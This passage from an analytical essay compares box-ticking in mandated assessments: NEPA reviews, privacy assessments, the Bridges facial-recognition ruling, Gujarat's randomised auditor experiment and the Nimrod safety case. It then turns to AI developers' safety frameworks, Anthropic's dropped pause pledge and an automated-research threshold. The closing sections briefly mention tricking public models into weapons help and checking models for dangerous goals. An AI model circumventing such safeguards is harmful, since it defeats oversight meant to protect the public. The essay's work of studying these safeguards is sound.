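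Central oversight has also weakened. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized the repeal of all its NEPA regulations, which had begun with an interim rule in February 2025. The Council had concluded that it had no authority to bind other agencies, and each agency's own procedures are now the main rules, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Council still issues guidance, and in September 2025 it told agencies that they need to consider only the "proposed action at hand", according to Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026). Agencies are also revising their own procedures. In June 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed what it called "minor changes", according to Guillén's *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules* (2026).

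Congress may restrict lawsuits too. The Senate voted 73–25 on 9 November 2026 to move towards debate on a bipartisan permitting bill (Jones, 2026, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*), but the bill had not become law by mid-November. Its sponsors hoped the Senate would pass it before the session ended, according to Law360's *Senate Leaders Unveil Project Permitting Overhaul*. Supporters say long reviews delay power lines and other infrastructure. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo opposing the bill, Bookbinder (2026) argues that it would exempt more projects and make the remaining duties unenforceable in court. The bill would also cut the time limit for suing from six years to 150 days, but Bookbinder doesn't think this matters much because project opponents usually sue quickly.

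If Taylor was right, these changes will make the agencies' own analysts lose influence, because they can no longer warn as credibly that a judge will stop the project. Agencies may also write shorter and franker statements once they are less afraid of judges. It is too early to tell, but a researcher could compare how much agencies change projects between the draft and final statements before and after 2025.

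### Two departments and one kind of chip

The E-Government Act of 2002 applied roughly the same approach to privacy. A federal agency must write a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before it develops or buys a system containing identifiable personal information. In its guidance, the White House budget office tells agencies to describe the risks, alternatives and ways to reduce the risks, and to identify the choices they made "as a result of performing the PIA". A truthful account of those choices would be direct evidence of whether the assessment was box-ticking.

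Bamberger and Mulligan compared how two departments carried out this duty in the mid-2000s. Both planned to put radio chips, which scanners can read without contact, into travel documents.

| | State Department | Homeland Security |
|---|---|---|
| Project | A chip in US passports with the holder's details and photo | A tag in foreign visitors' entry forms with only an ID number |
| Length of assessment | A page and a half | 48 pages |
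| Privacy risks | Not discussed | Listed with ways to reduce them |
| Official in charge of privacy | An assistant secretary with other duties | A dedicated officer reporting to the department's head |
| What happened | Adopted, with extra protections | Abandoned in 2007 |

Bamberger and Mulligan give the total of 48 pages in their introduction. They later put the two documents at eight and 33 pages, or 41 in total, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison.

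The State Department's assessment didn't mention the radio technology. Its officials had discussed "skimming", in which a stranger secretly reads the chip from a distance, as early as January 2003, but they didn't order tests of the passport's vulnerability until February 2005, several months after completing the assessment. That month the department proposed to leave the data unencrypted, arguing that the chip held only what was already printed in the passport. This didn't address the objection about skimming, because a thief can't read the printed page of a closed passport from a distance.

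After public criticism, the department made the passports safer by adding encryption, shielding in the cover, and a code that restricted access to authorised readers. The launch was a year late. The assessment was box-ticking even though the project changed, because it identified no risks and so did not lead to these improvements.

Homeland Security's assessments described how data would move through the system, who would have access and what could go wrong. A privacy advocacy group called the work "high-quality". The department's privacy officer also met privacy and immigration groups. Bamberger and Mulligan report that the concerns these groups raised influenced later assessments and the final design, but they don't identify which features changed.

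The department dropped the tags in February 2007. Tests at border crossings had found that the tags were unreliable, and a tag couldn't prove that the person leaving the country was the one who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the privacy process contributed greatly to this decision by exposing the programme to scrutiny. They may be right, but the problems government auditors described were technical, and the department might have found them without that process.

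### What the privacy office did

Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the better assessments largely to Homeland Security's privacy office. Congress had required the new department to appoint a privacy officer, and its first Secretary, Tom Ridge, chose Nuala O'Connor Kelly, a respected specialist. Kelly belonged to Ridge's senior leadership team and reported directly to him. She prevented the department and the White House from editing her office's assessments, hired lawyers and technologists, and placed privacy staff in the operating divisions. The visitor programme had its own privacy officer, who could raise problems while colleagues were still designing the system.

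Kelly could also tell reluctant colleagues that Congress, the press and the public would hear about their failures, much as Taylor's environmental analysts could point to the courts. The State Department had experienced privacy staff, but none had comparable authority. In 2005 the assistant secretary responsible for privacy left to become an ambassador, and the post stayed empty for more than a year.

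Bamberger and Mulligan also offer a weaker explanation, that Homeland Security officials had to explain their projects to an advisory committee of outside experts, mainly from business and universities. The department announced the committee's first members in February 2005, after it had written both assessments, so the committee can't explain why the assessments were good, though it may have affected what happened later.

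Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the office from everything else that differed. Homeland Security was a new department with few settled habits. Its visitor programme was under pressure from Congress, where Senator Joseph Lieberman had complained in 2003 that the department hadn't published a privacy assessment for it. The two systems also held different data about different people. Much of the evidence about the office comes from an interview with Kelly, who, as might be expected, thought well of it. Bamberger and Mulligan call their analysis preliminary.

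In Homeland Security as a whole, 76% of the systems that needed an assessment had no complete and current one in the 2006 financial year, compared with 16% across the government. This could be because even a strong office can't cover a large department, or because the office grew weaker after Kelly left. Kelly had resigned by then, and the post had been vacant for ten months before a less assertive successor took over. The State Department reported assessments for 151% of the systems that needed them, apparently because it counted differently, so ranking departments by completion rate would have put it far ahead.

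### Privacy assessments since then

The best later evidence is a survey of 24 large agencies in *Dedicated Leadership Can Improve Programs and Address Challenges* (2022), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Twenty said privacy assessments generally had a beneficial effect on system design. But only six said they always started assessments early enough to affect design decisions, and the other 18 said they sometimes did. One agency admitted that it often wrote them when the system was mostly or entirely finished. Outside experts told GAO that late assessments generally just describe the system as it is.

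Twelve agencies also said their privacy staff only sometimes knew about every system that needed an assessment, and one said they never did. For example, an employee can start using an online service without telling the privacy office. In 2021, GAO found that 13 of 14 agencies didn't know which outside facial recognition systems their employees were using. Just over half of the 24 agencies said they couldn't always hold the staff in charge of a system accountable for completing its assessment.

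The survey respondents were privacy officials, who have an interest in describing their work as useful, so their admissions of failure are more believable than their claims of success. GAO didn't count how many systems the assessments had changed.

GAO recommended that Congress consider requiring a dedicated senior privacy official at every agency that lacked one. At half the agencies, the official in charge of privacy was also the chief information officer or that person's deputy, a job with many other duties. Homeland Security and Justice, the only two departments required by law to have a privacy chief, generally had thorough policies for complying with privacy rules and coordinating with other offices. But neither had a full strategy for managing privacy risk or for monitoring its safeguards, and 35% of the jobs in Homeland Security's privacy office were vacant. The survey therefore only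 modestly supports Bamberger and Mulligan's explanation.

In a 2025 dispute, a late privacy assessment changed little. The Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, set up a system for emailing the entire civil service, and two employees sued because the agency hadn't published a privacy assessment. The agency argued that the law didn't require one, but published one about a week later. A judge then declined to halt the system, and the emails continued.

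### A court examines a police force's assessments

In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), British judges looked more closely at the assessments behind an algorithmic system. South Wales Police had used cameras to scan people's faces in public and compare them with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged two deployments, in December 2017 and March 2018, and the system's continuing use. The police had written a data protection impact assessment, which UK law requires for high-risk uses of personal data, and a separate equality assessment.

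The Court of Appeal of England and Wales found the data protection assessment inadequate because the police had wrongly assumed that their use of the system was lawful. The court ruled it unlawful because the rules left officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras, and the assessment hadn't dealt with the risks created by that freedom. A diligent official could have made the same mistake, and the judges rejected several other criticisms of the assessment. The police had acknowledged that people might find the cameras intrusive, had explained that the system would scan large numbers of the public, and had tried to address the right to privacy.

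The ruling on equality is more relevant to box-ticking. British public bodies must consider how their policies might lead to discrimination, and the Court of Appeal held that they must do so with rigour and that "it is not a question of ticking boxes." The police had completed an initial equality assessment in April 2017 and never followed it up. A lower court had accepted that document as proof that the police had considered the issue, much as American judges accepted employers' grievance procedures as evidence of fairness. The Court of Appeal instead asked what the police had done to find out whether the software was biased.

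The police had done very little to check the software. They had never had it independently tested, and the manufacturer wouldn't release details of its training data, for commercial reasons. The court accepted that the manufacturer's secrecy might be understandable, but ruled that it didn't relieve the police of their own duty. It also ruled that having an officer check each match before anyone acted on it wasn't enough, since people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

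The police reported that an officer had reviewed 290 alerts and found 208 to be false. Of the false alerts, 98.5% involved people recorded as "white north European", and the officer saw no sign of bias. But the police had deleted the data on everyone who didn't trigger an alert, so nobody knew how many people from each group had walked past the cameras.

That missing number could reverse the conclusion. About 205 of the false alerts involved white people and three involved others. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 people passed the cameras.

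| People who weren't white | False alerts per 10,000 white people | False alerts per 10,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.7 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 22.8 | 3 |

The officer's figures are consistent with both rows. In the top row, the system wrongly flags people who aren't white about one and a half times as often as white people, and in the bottom row, about an eighth as often.

The court didn't find that the software was biased, and it confirmed that the equality duty, like NEPA, concerns the process and not the outcome. But the judges expected more investigation than the court in *Seven County* did. They required a public body to take reasonable steps to obtain information it didn't have, even if that meant testing a supplier's product.

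South Wales Police stopped using live facial recognition after the judgment. The force and London's Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, test the software. The results were published in 2023, more than five years after the first deployment that Bridges challenged. They showed no statistically significant difference by sex or ethnicity at the settings the police used, but more false matches for black people at less strict settings, which gave the police a reason to avoid those settings.

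## What happens when the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor?

South Wales Police had an outside laboratory test its face-recognition software only after losing in court. Laws that require an outside check from the start usually rely on a third-party auditor, a firm that the audited organisation often chooses and pays. An experiment in India found that such auditors routinely reported dirty factories as clean, and became far more honest when someone other than the factories assigned, paid and checked them. Copying that reform for algorithms would be difficult, mainly because measurements are harder to repeat on a hiring tool than on a factory chimney.

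### An audit that cost less than the measurements

The Indian state of Gujarat introduced pollution audits in 1996, after farmers went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Plants that could pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

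The scheme was strict on paper. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). But plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

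The board barely looked at the reports because it didn't trust them. According to a teaching case from the HKS Case Program (2016), plant owners sued to end the scheme, complaining that the board had never done anything with the reports, but they lost in 2010.

### What the experiment changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system on all 473 plants that needed an audit in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

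- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The auditors knew that these backchecks were possible.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

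Towards the end, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck particulate readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

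The first row shows the gap between the share of readings that auditors put within the limits under the old system (about 85%) and the share that backchecks put there (56%). The new system cut these false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, when 59% did. They seem to have favoured numbers just below the limit, which were unlikely to attract attention.

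Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more honest at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come from better auditors joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

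The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. So only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest audit. The average fall in pollution also depends on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

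### Why nobody knows which part worked

The experiment had too few plants to test each of the four parts separately, and some of them would probably fail alone. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can take a higher fee without doing better audits. If the plant still chooses the auditor, a reputation for leniency helps auditors get hired even with backchecks. Random assignment helps little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

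There are two clues. The pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors whose work the colleges had just checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they hadn't expected checks. But the researchers didn't randomise either of these things, so both are weaker evidence than the main comparison.

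In the cost model described earlier, a firm deciding whether to fake one assessment would often accept a 20% chance of a check. An auditor has more to lose because it has many clients. If each plant has a 20% chance of a backcheck, a team that falsifies reports for 15 plants has a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵) that someone will recheck at least one of them. For a team with only three clients, the chance is 49%. Backchecks should therefore work best where each auditor has many clients and would lose them all if it were caught.

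### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court also had to give permission, so the new rules took effect only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, and the plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a press release from the time, announced that the auditors' work would also be double-checked.

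3ie, which funded the experiment, reports that by 2019 the board still hadn't started on-site backchecks. Officials read the audit reports themselves instead. A former official said the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie suspects that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, kept the board from doing more.

Gujarat adopted the parts that software could handle but left out backchecks, which reveal false readings. Auditors may still be more honest than before, since plants can no longer choose a lenient one, but the board can't find out whether they are without backchecks.

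India's national government has since adopted part of this approach. Its Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025, also assign auditors at random. If a government officer's findings conflict with an auditor's, the officer's normally prevail, according to *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an analysis by two law students published by Law and Other Things. This safeguard is weaker than a random backcheck because it applies only when an officer happens to have examined the same plant. The rules also don't require anyone to publish the audit reports.

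### Most companies missed their own weaknesses

Listed companies in the United States also choose and pay their auditors, but those auditors face more supervision than Gujarat's did. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a body that decides who may audit listed companies and can fine auditors.

In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) studied companies that had weak financial controls when they made accounting errors they later had to correct. Only 32.4% had reported a serious weakness at the time. The rest had declared their controls effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported weaknesses fell over the years.

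Larger companies were less likely to report a weakness, as were companies that needed outside capital and those that paid their auditor more for non-audit services. These patterns fit a conflict of interest but don't prove one. Listed companies all pay their own auditors, so Rice and Weber had no comparison group like the one in Gujarat. Some weaknesses may also have been obvious only in hindsight. A company that reported a weakness and fixed it before making an error would not be in the sample, so the 32.4% figure may understate how well the reports work.

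A follow-up by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu found that companies that had reported weaknesses before correcting their accounts were more likely to be penalised than those that hadn't, according to the American Accounting Association. Of 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010, 134 had reported weaknesses beforehand (Global Compliance News, 2015). One likely reason for the difference in penalties is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it. New York employers that publish a low impact ratio face a similar problem.

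### Which factory auditors find violations

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check for child labour, unpaid wages and fire hazards at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The study compared audits of the same factory over time, so permanent differences between factories can't explain the results.

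An average audit found 6.5 violations. When the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, auditors reported 8% fewer, or about 5.9. They also reported 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. All-female and mixed teams reported about 6% more than all-male ones. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses instead of two would find about one more violation. Graduate degrees made no detectable difference.

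The effect of payment is small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat, although the two studies measure different things. In the payment study, the brand usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid often had little chance to choose a lenient auditor. Letting a firm choose its auditor may therefore do more harm than letting it pay the auditor.

Short and colleagues, however, had no backchecks, so they could count only the violations that auditors reported, not how many each factory really had. A stricter team could have recorded trivial faults, though the researchers limited the count to categories that auditors interpret the same way everywhere. Because the data come from a single auditing company, the study also can't show whether a more lenient competitor would have won the factories' business.

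### A certified factory in Karachi

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a private standard for safe and fair workplaces. Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, reports in its *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* that the building had no fire alarms and that two exits on the second floor were permanently locked.

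One organisation owned the certification standard, and a related body accredited the firms that issued certificates. One of those firms, the Italian company RINA, certified the Ali Enterprises factory but never visited it. RINA had subcontracted the inspection to a local company that the accreditation body had not approved.

RINA replied that the factory had met the standard when auditors visited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions had changed since. But one worker recalled, in testimony published by the Clean Clothes Campaign, that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on the days auditors came. An unannounced second visit a week or two after the audit could have helped show which account was right, and might have exposed the locked exits before the fire.

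Who paid the auditors does not fully explain the disaster. The German retailer KiK, a major customer, said in a statement published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* that it had arranged its own independent audits, and that the auditors had returned until they had no fire safety findings left, most recently in December 2011. A buyer that wants to keep ordering can also be content with a clean report. Even an auditor with no conflict of interest will miss a hazard that the factory hides on the day of the audit.

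### What an AI backcheck would involve

In Gujarat, the backcheckers measured the same pollutants at the same outlet and with the same methods as the auditors had, then compared the results with a legal limit. To check an algorithm audit in the same way, a backchecker needs access to data, an agreed measure, and a system that hasn't changed since the audit.

For a hiring tool, the check could take any of the forms in this table.

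| What the backchecker does | Access needed | What it could expose | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculates the results | The auditor's data file and method | Wrong formulas, or groups left out of the calculation | Invented data |
| Draws the records again from the tool's logs | Each applicant's score and outcome, sex and race where known, the employer's cutoff, and the software version | Invented data or missing applicants | Logs that someone altered |
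| Sends matched test applications to the live tool | An account that the vendor can't recognise as a tester's | A live tool that differs from the audited one | Problems that appear only with real applicants |

Recalculating the results takes little work, but it would not catch an auditor who started with meaningless data, such as the random scores in one New York audit. Drawing the records again would catch this, but only if the organisation has kept them all, which South Wales Police had not. A law that relies on backchecks would have to give the backchecker a right to collect the records without going through the auditor, and require organisations to keep them.

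A backchecker who uses new applicants instead of the same records also has to allow for chance. Suppose a tool truly selects 40% of men and 36% of women, and the auditor correctly reports an impact ratio of 0.90. A backchecker who looks at 200 new men and 200 new women could easily get any ratio from 0.70 to 1.16. With 5,000 of each, the range narrows to about 0.86 to 0.95. Many employers don't have that many applicants in a year, so a backchecker often won't be able to show from new applicants that a single audit was false. A regulator could still compare an auditor's results with backchecks across many clients, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and look for errors that consistently favour the client.

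It is harder to agree on how to measure safety than on how to measure selection rates. Whether a tester can get a chatbot to give dangerous instructions depends partly on how hard the tester tries. An auditor who finds nothing in a day may have been honest even if a backchecker succeeds after a month. The regulator would have to set the method and the amount of effort in advance, and auditors would have to save every prompt and answer. A backchecker could then rerun each prompt several times, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

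Software can also change overnight. Unless the vendor keeps a copy of the audited version and its settings, it can explain away any bad result as RINA did, by arguing that conditions were different on the day of the audit. A vendor that builds on another company's model may have to rely on that company to keep the copy.

Assigning the auditors at random would be easier, but each new auditor may need weeks to understand a complicated system. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in fields such as financial auditing, assignments could last longer than a year for this reason. But Short and colleagues' results suggest that auditors who return to the same client report slightly less, so a regulator would have to weigh an auditor's knowledge of the system against this drop in reporting.

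Even honest audits need penalties to change what firms do. In Gujarat, the board was unlikely to penalize plants slightly over the pollution limit, and those plants showed no detectable improvement. More truthful auditors in New York would give job seekers better information, but the city's hiring law would still let employers keep using a biased tool.

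## Do safety cases and AI developers' safety frameworks stop unsafe projects?

No single measurement shows whether a military aircraft or a powerful AI model is safe, unlike the pollution readings that Gujarat's inspectors could compare with a legal limit. The people responsible for the aircraft or model instead write an argument that it is safe enough, and someone decides whether to accept it. A British inquiry found that such an argument can take years to write and still miss the fault that destroys the aircraft. AI developers' safety frameworks have led to some real safeguards, but Anthropic has dropped most of the requirement to stop unsafe projects from its framework, which is among the best documented.

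### An aircraft that everyone thought was safe

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers list the hazards, such as fuel leaking near a hot pipe, judge how likely and how serious each one is, and explain what keeps it under control. A hazard stays "open" until they have done this. The operator or regulator can reject the case, so in principle nobody uses the system until someone has shown that it is safe.

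On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. A military board of inquiry found that leaking fuel had touched a hot-air pipe, The Independent reported.

The Nimrod had a safety case, completed in March 2005. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, did the first two phases of the work, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The official inquiry report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

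Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The risk of a fire around the hot-air duct was in both groups. But at handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished. The ministry's team signed off the work with QinetiQ's support, although neither had read the reports properly. When the team then had to rate the open hazards, it rated the duct fire as tolerable. In a summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave concluded that if the writers of the safety case had used proper skill and care, they would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss.

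This was box-ticking on a large scale, and Haddon-Cave blamed much of it on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Doing the real work would have saved 14 lives, but in the earlier cost model, people who were sure the aircraft was safe would have put that benefit close to zero. The safety case may have been worse than none, because without it the ministry would have known that nobody had checked the duct.

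The Haddon-Cave Review made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. It attacked a culture of "paper safety" and proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would look for danger instead of confirming that there was none. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the Review wanted these documents to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". "Home-grown" means that the people who run the aircraft should do much of the work, because the ministry had contracted most of it out and then accepted what the contractors produced.

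An inquiry like this can show how a safety case fails, but not how often. Officials order inquiries after disasters, so inquiries miss the careless safety cases for aircraft that never caught fire and the careful ones that led engineers to remove a hazard. To estimate how often safety cases fail, researchers would have to check a random sample of them against the machines they describe, including machines that have had no accidents. Haddon-Cave was also judging in hindsight when he concluded that better work would have saved XV230, but his view is persuasive because the duct was already on the list of hazards.

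### If-then promises about AI

AI developers have a harder task, because they have to plan for abilities that their models may not have yet. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other companies have since published similar frameworks. In its original form, the procedure works like this:

1. The company names a dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.
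2. It tests whether a new model has that capability or is close to it.
3. If so, the company must have certain safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security against theft of the model.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, it delays the model.

Anthropic's first safety policy was a gate because it could delay training. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

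In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with something closer to a safety case. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, so the company would instead argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. An argument can take in more evidence than a fixed test, but it is also easier to pass when the people writing it already expect it to succeed, as they did with the Nimrod safety case.

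Anthropic's safety framework changed how it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, so it added filters and tighter security at launch. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology without definite proof. Users got a more restricted product in both cases, so the precautions were not box-ticking. But both companies still released their models, and no large developer seems to have publicly abandoned one because of its framework.

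Eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic also lowered the security standard the model would have to meet. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this, and that weapon-makers were more likely to get help by tricking the public version than from a stolen copy. That may well be right, but a standard only weakly constrains a company that can change it the week before it applies.

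The filters also had an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic did not notice at the time and disclosed in August 2026, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anyone who read the policy during those months would have thought the protection was complete, so practice fell short of the policy. But the policy requires Anthropic to report notable departures from the safeguards it has described, which may be why the public heard about this lapse.

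### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

Company frameworks like these became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Edelman described a similar process in employment law, where employers' own practices became the legal standard.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the law doesn't define how much risk is too much, and a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason. The state therefore mainly checks whether a company keeps its own promises. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

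The EU goes further on paper. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign the code of practice, which critics say industry weakened, must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and proceed only if a model stays within it. They send their frameworks and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers, and it can have a model withdrawn from the market. These powers could stop an unsafe project, but companies still set the acceptable level of risk, so much depends on whether officials are willing to challenge that level.

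Anthropic covers some legal requirements in separate documents, so outsiders can't assume that a regulator could enforce every promise in Anthropic's voluntary policy.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the general commitment to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

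The argument is serious, and a regulator that could restrain every developer would solve the problem better than a single company can. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. Anthropic concedes in the new policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the commitment before keeping it required a sacrifice, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing requires one. In Anthropic's defence, if it would have broken the pledge under pressure, withdrawing it openly was better than letting people rely on it.

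Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risks, and Anthropic can't yet match their safeguards. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the temptation to skimp on safety is strongest. In the policy, Anthropic also says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations, but that leaves the decision to the company.

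### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Within nine months of the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met one of the policy's most serious thresholds. It concerns automated research, because AI that speeds up AI development could bring all the other dangers sooner. A company would meet the threshold if its AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also meet the threshold if its AI capabilities were improving at twice the normal rate, automation plausibly explained much of the increase, and the trend seemed likely to bring even greater acceleration.

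Doubling here means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms normally make development nine times as effective in a year. At double the rate, they would make it 81 times (9 × 9) as effective in a year.

Anthropic has to compare its current pace with the fastest sustained pace it reached without much help from AI, so the result depends on what it thinks caused earlier progress. In an invented example, the pace is 10 units in 2024, 15 in 2025 and 24 in 2026. The ratio is 1.6 (24 to 15) if human researchers caused the 2025 increase, but 2.4 (24 to 10), well past the threshold, if AI caused it. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic was fairly confident in August 2026 that factors other than AI explained the actual increase in 2025.

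The company's public position changed quickly that autumn, as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold |
| 14 August | It published a risk report, covering models up to 15 July, that put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Its share prospectus warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
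| 2 November | It added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published two assessments |
| 9 November | Anthropic stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself |
| 10 November | It stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models |

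The last two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's pace of research. Allowing for expectations is also sensible, because a test can show that models are improving faster only after the research behind them is over, so a safeguard triggered by the test will be late.

METR, which had read the private version of the August report, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models at the time was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private report and thought the public version understated the case.

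*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private report's central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. The public wording was therefore defensible. But the private report also called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two, and readers of the public version needed to know that. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR as well as at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

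Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate of the acceleration by October as about two, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide to show whether the company is above or below two, so the estimate makes a poor trigger. Who makes the judgment therefore matters as much as the measurement, and Anthropic makes that judgment itself.

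### What Anthropic had to do next

For the threshold, the policy sets out the measures Anthropic plans to take itself and those it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to taking alone.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do | What it thinks every developer should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or misuse of the model | Run ambitious security research projects, and become better than its outside bug hunters at finding ways around its safeguards | Even teams backed by leading states couldn't use the model to make a catastrophe much more likely |
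| Malicious employees | Keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them | Even insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, couldn't do so |
| Dangerous goals in the model | Test its behaviour systematically, partly by studying its internal workings | The model has no such goals, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |

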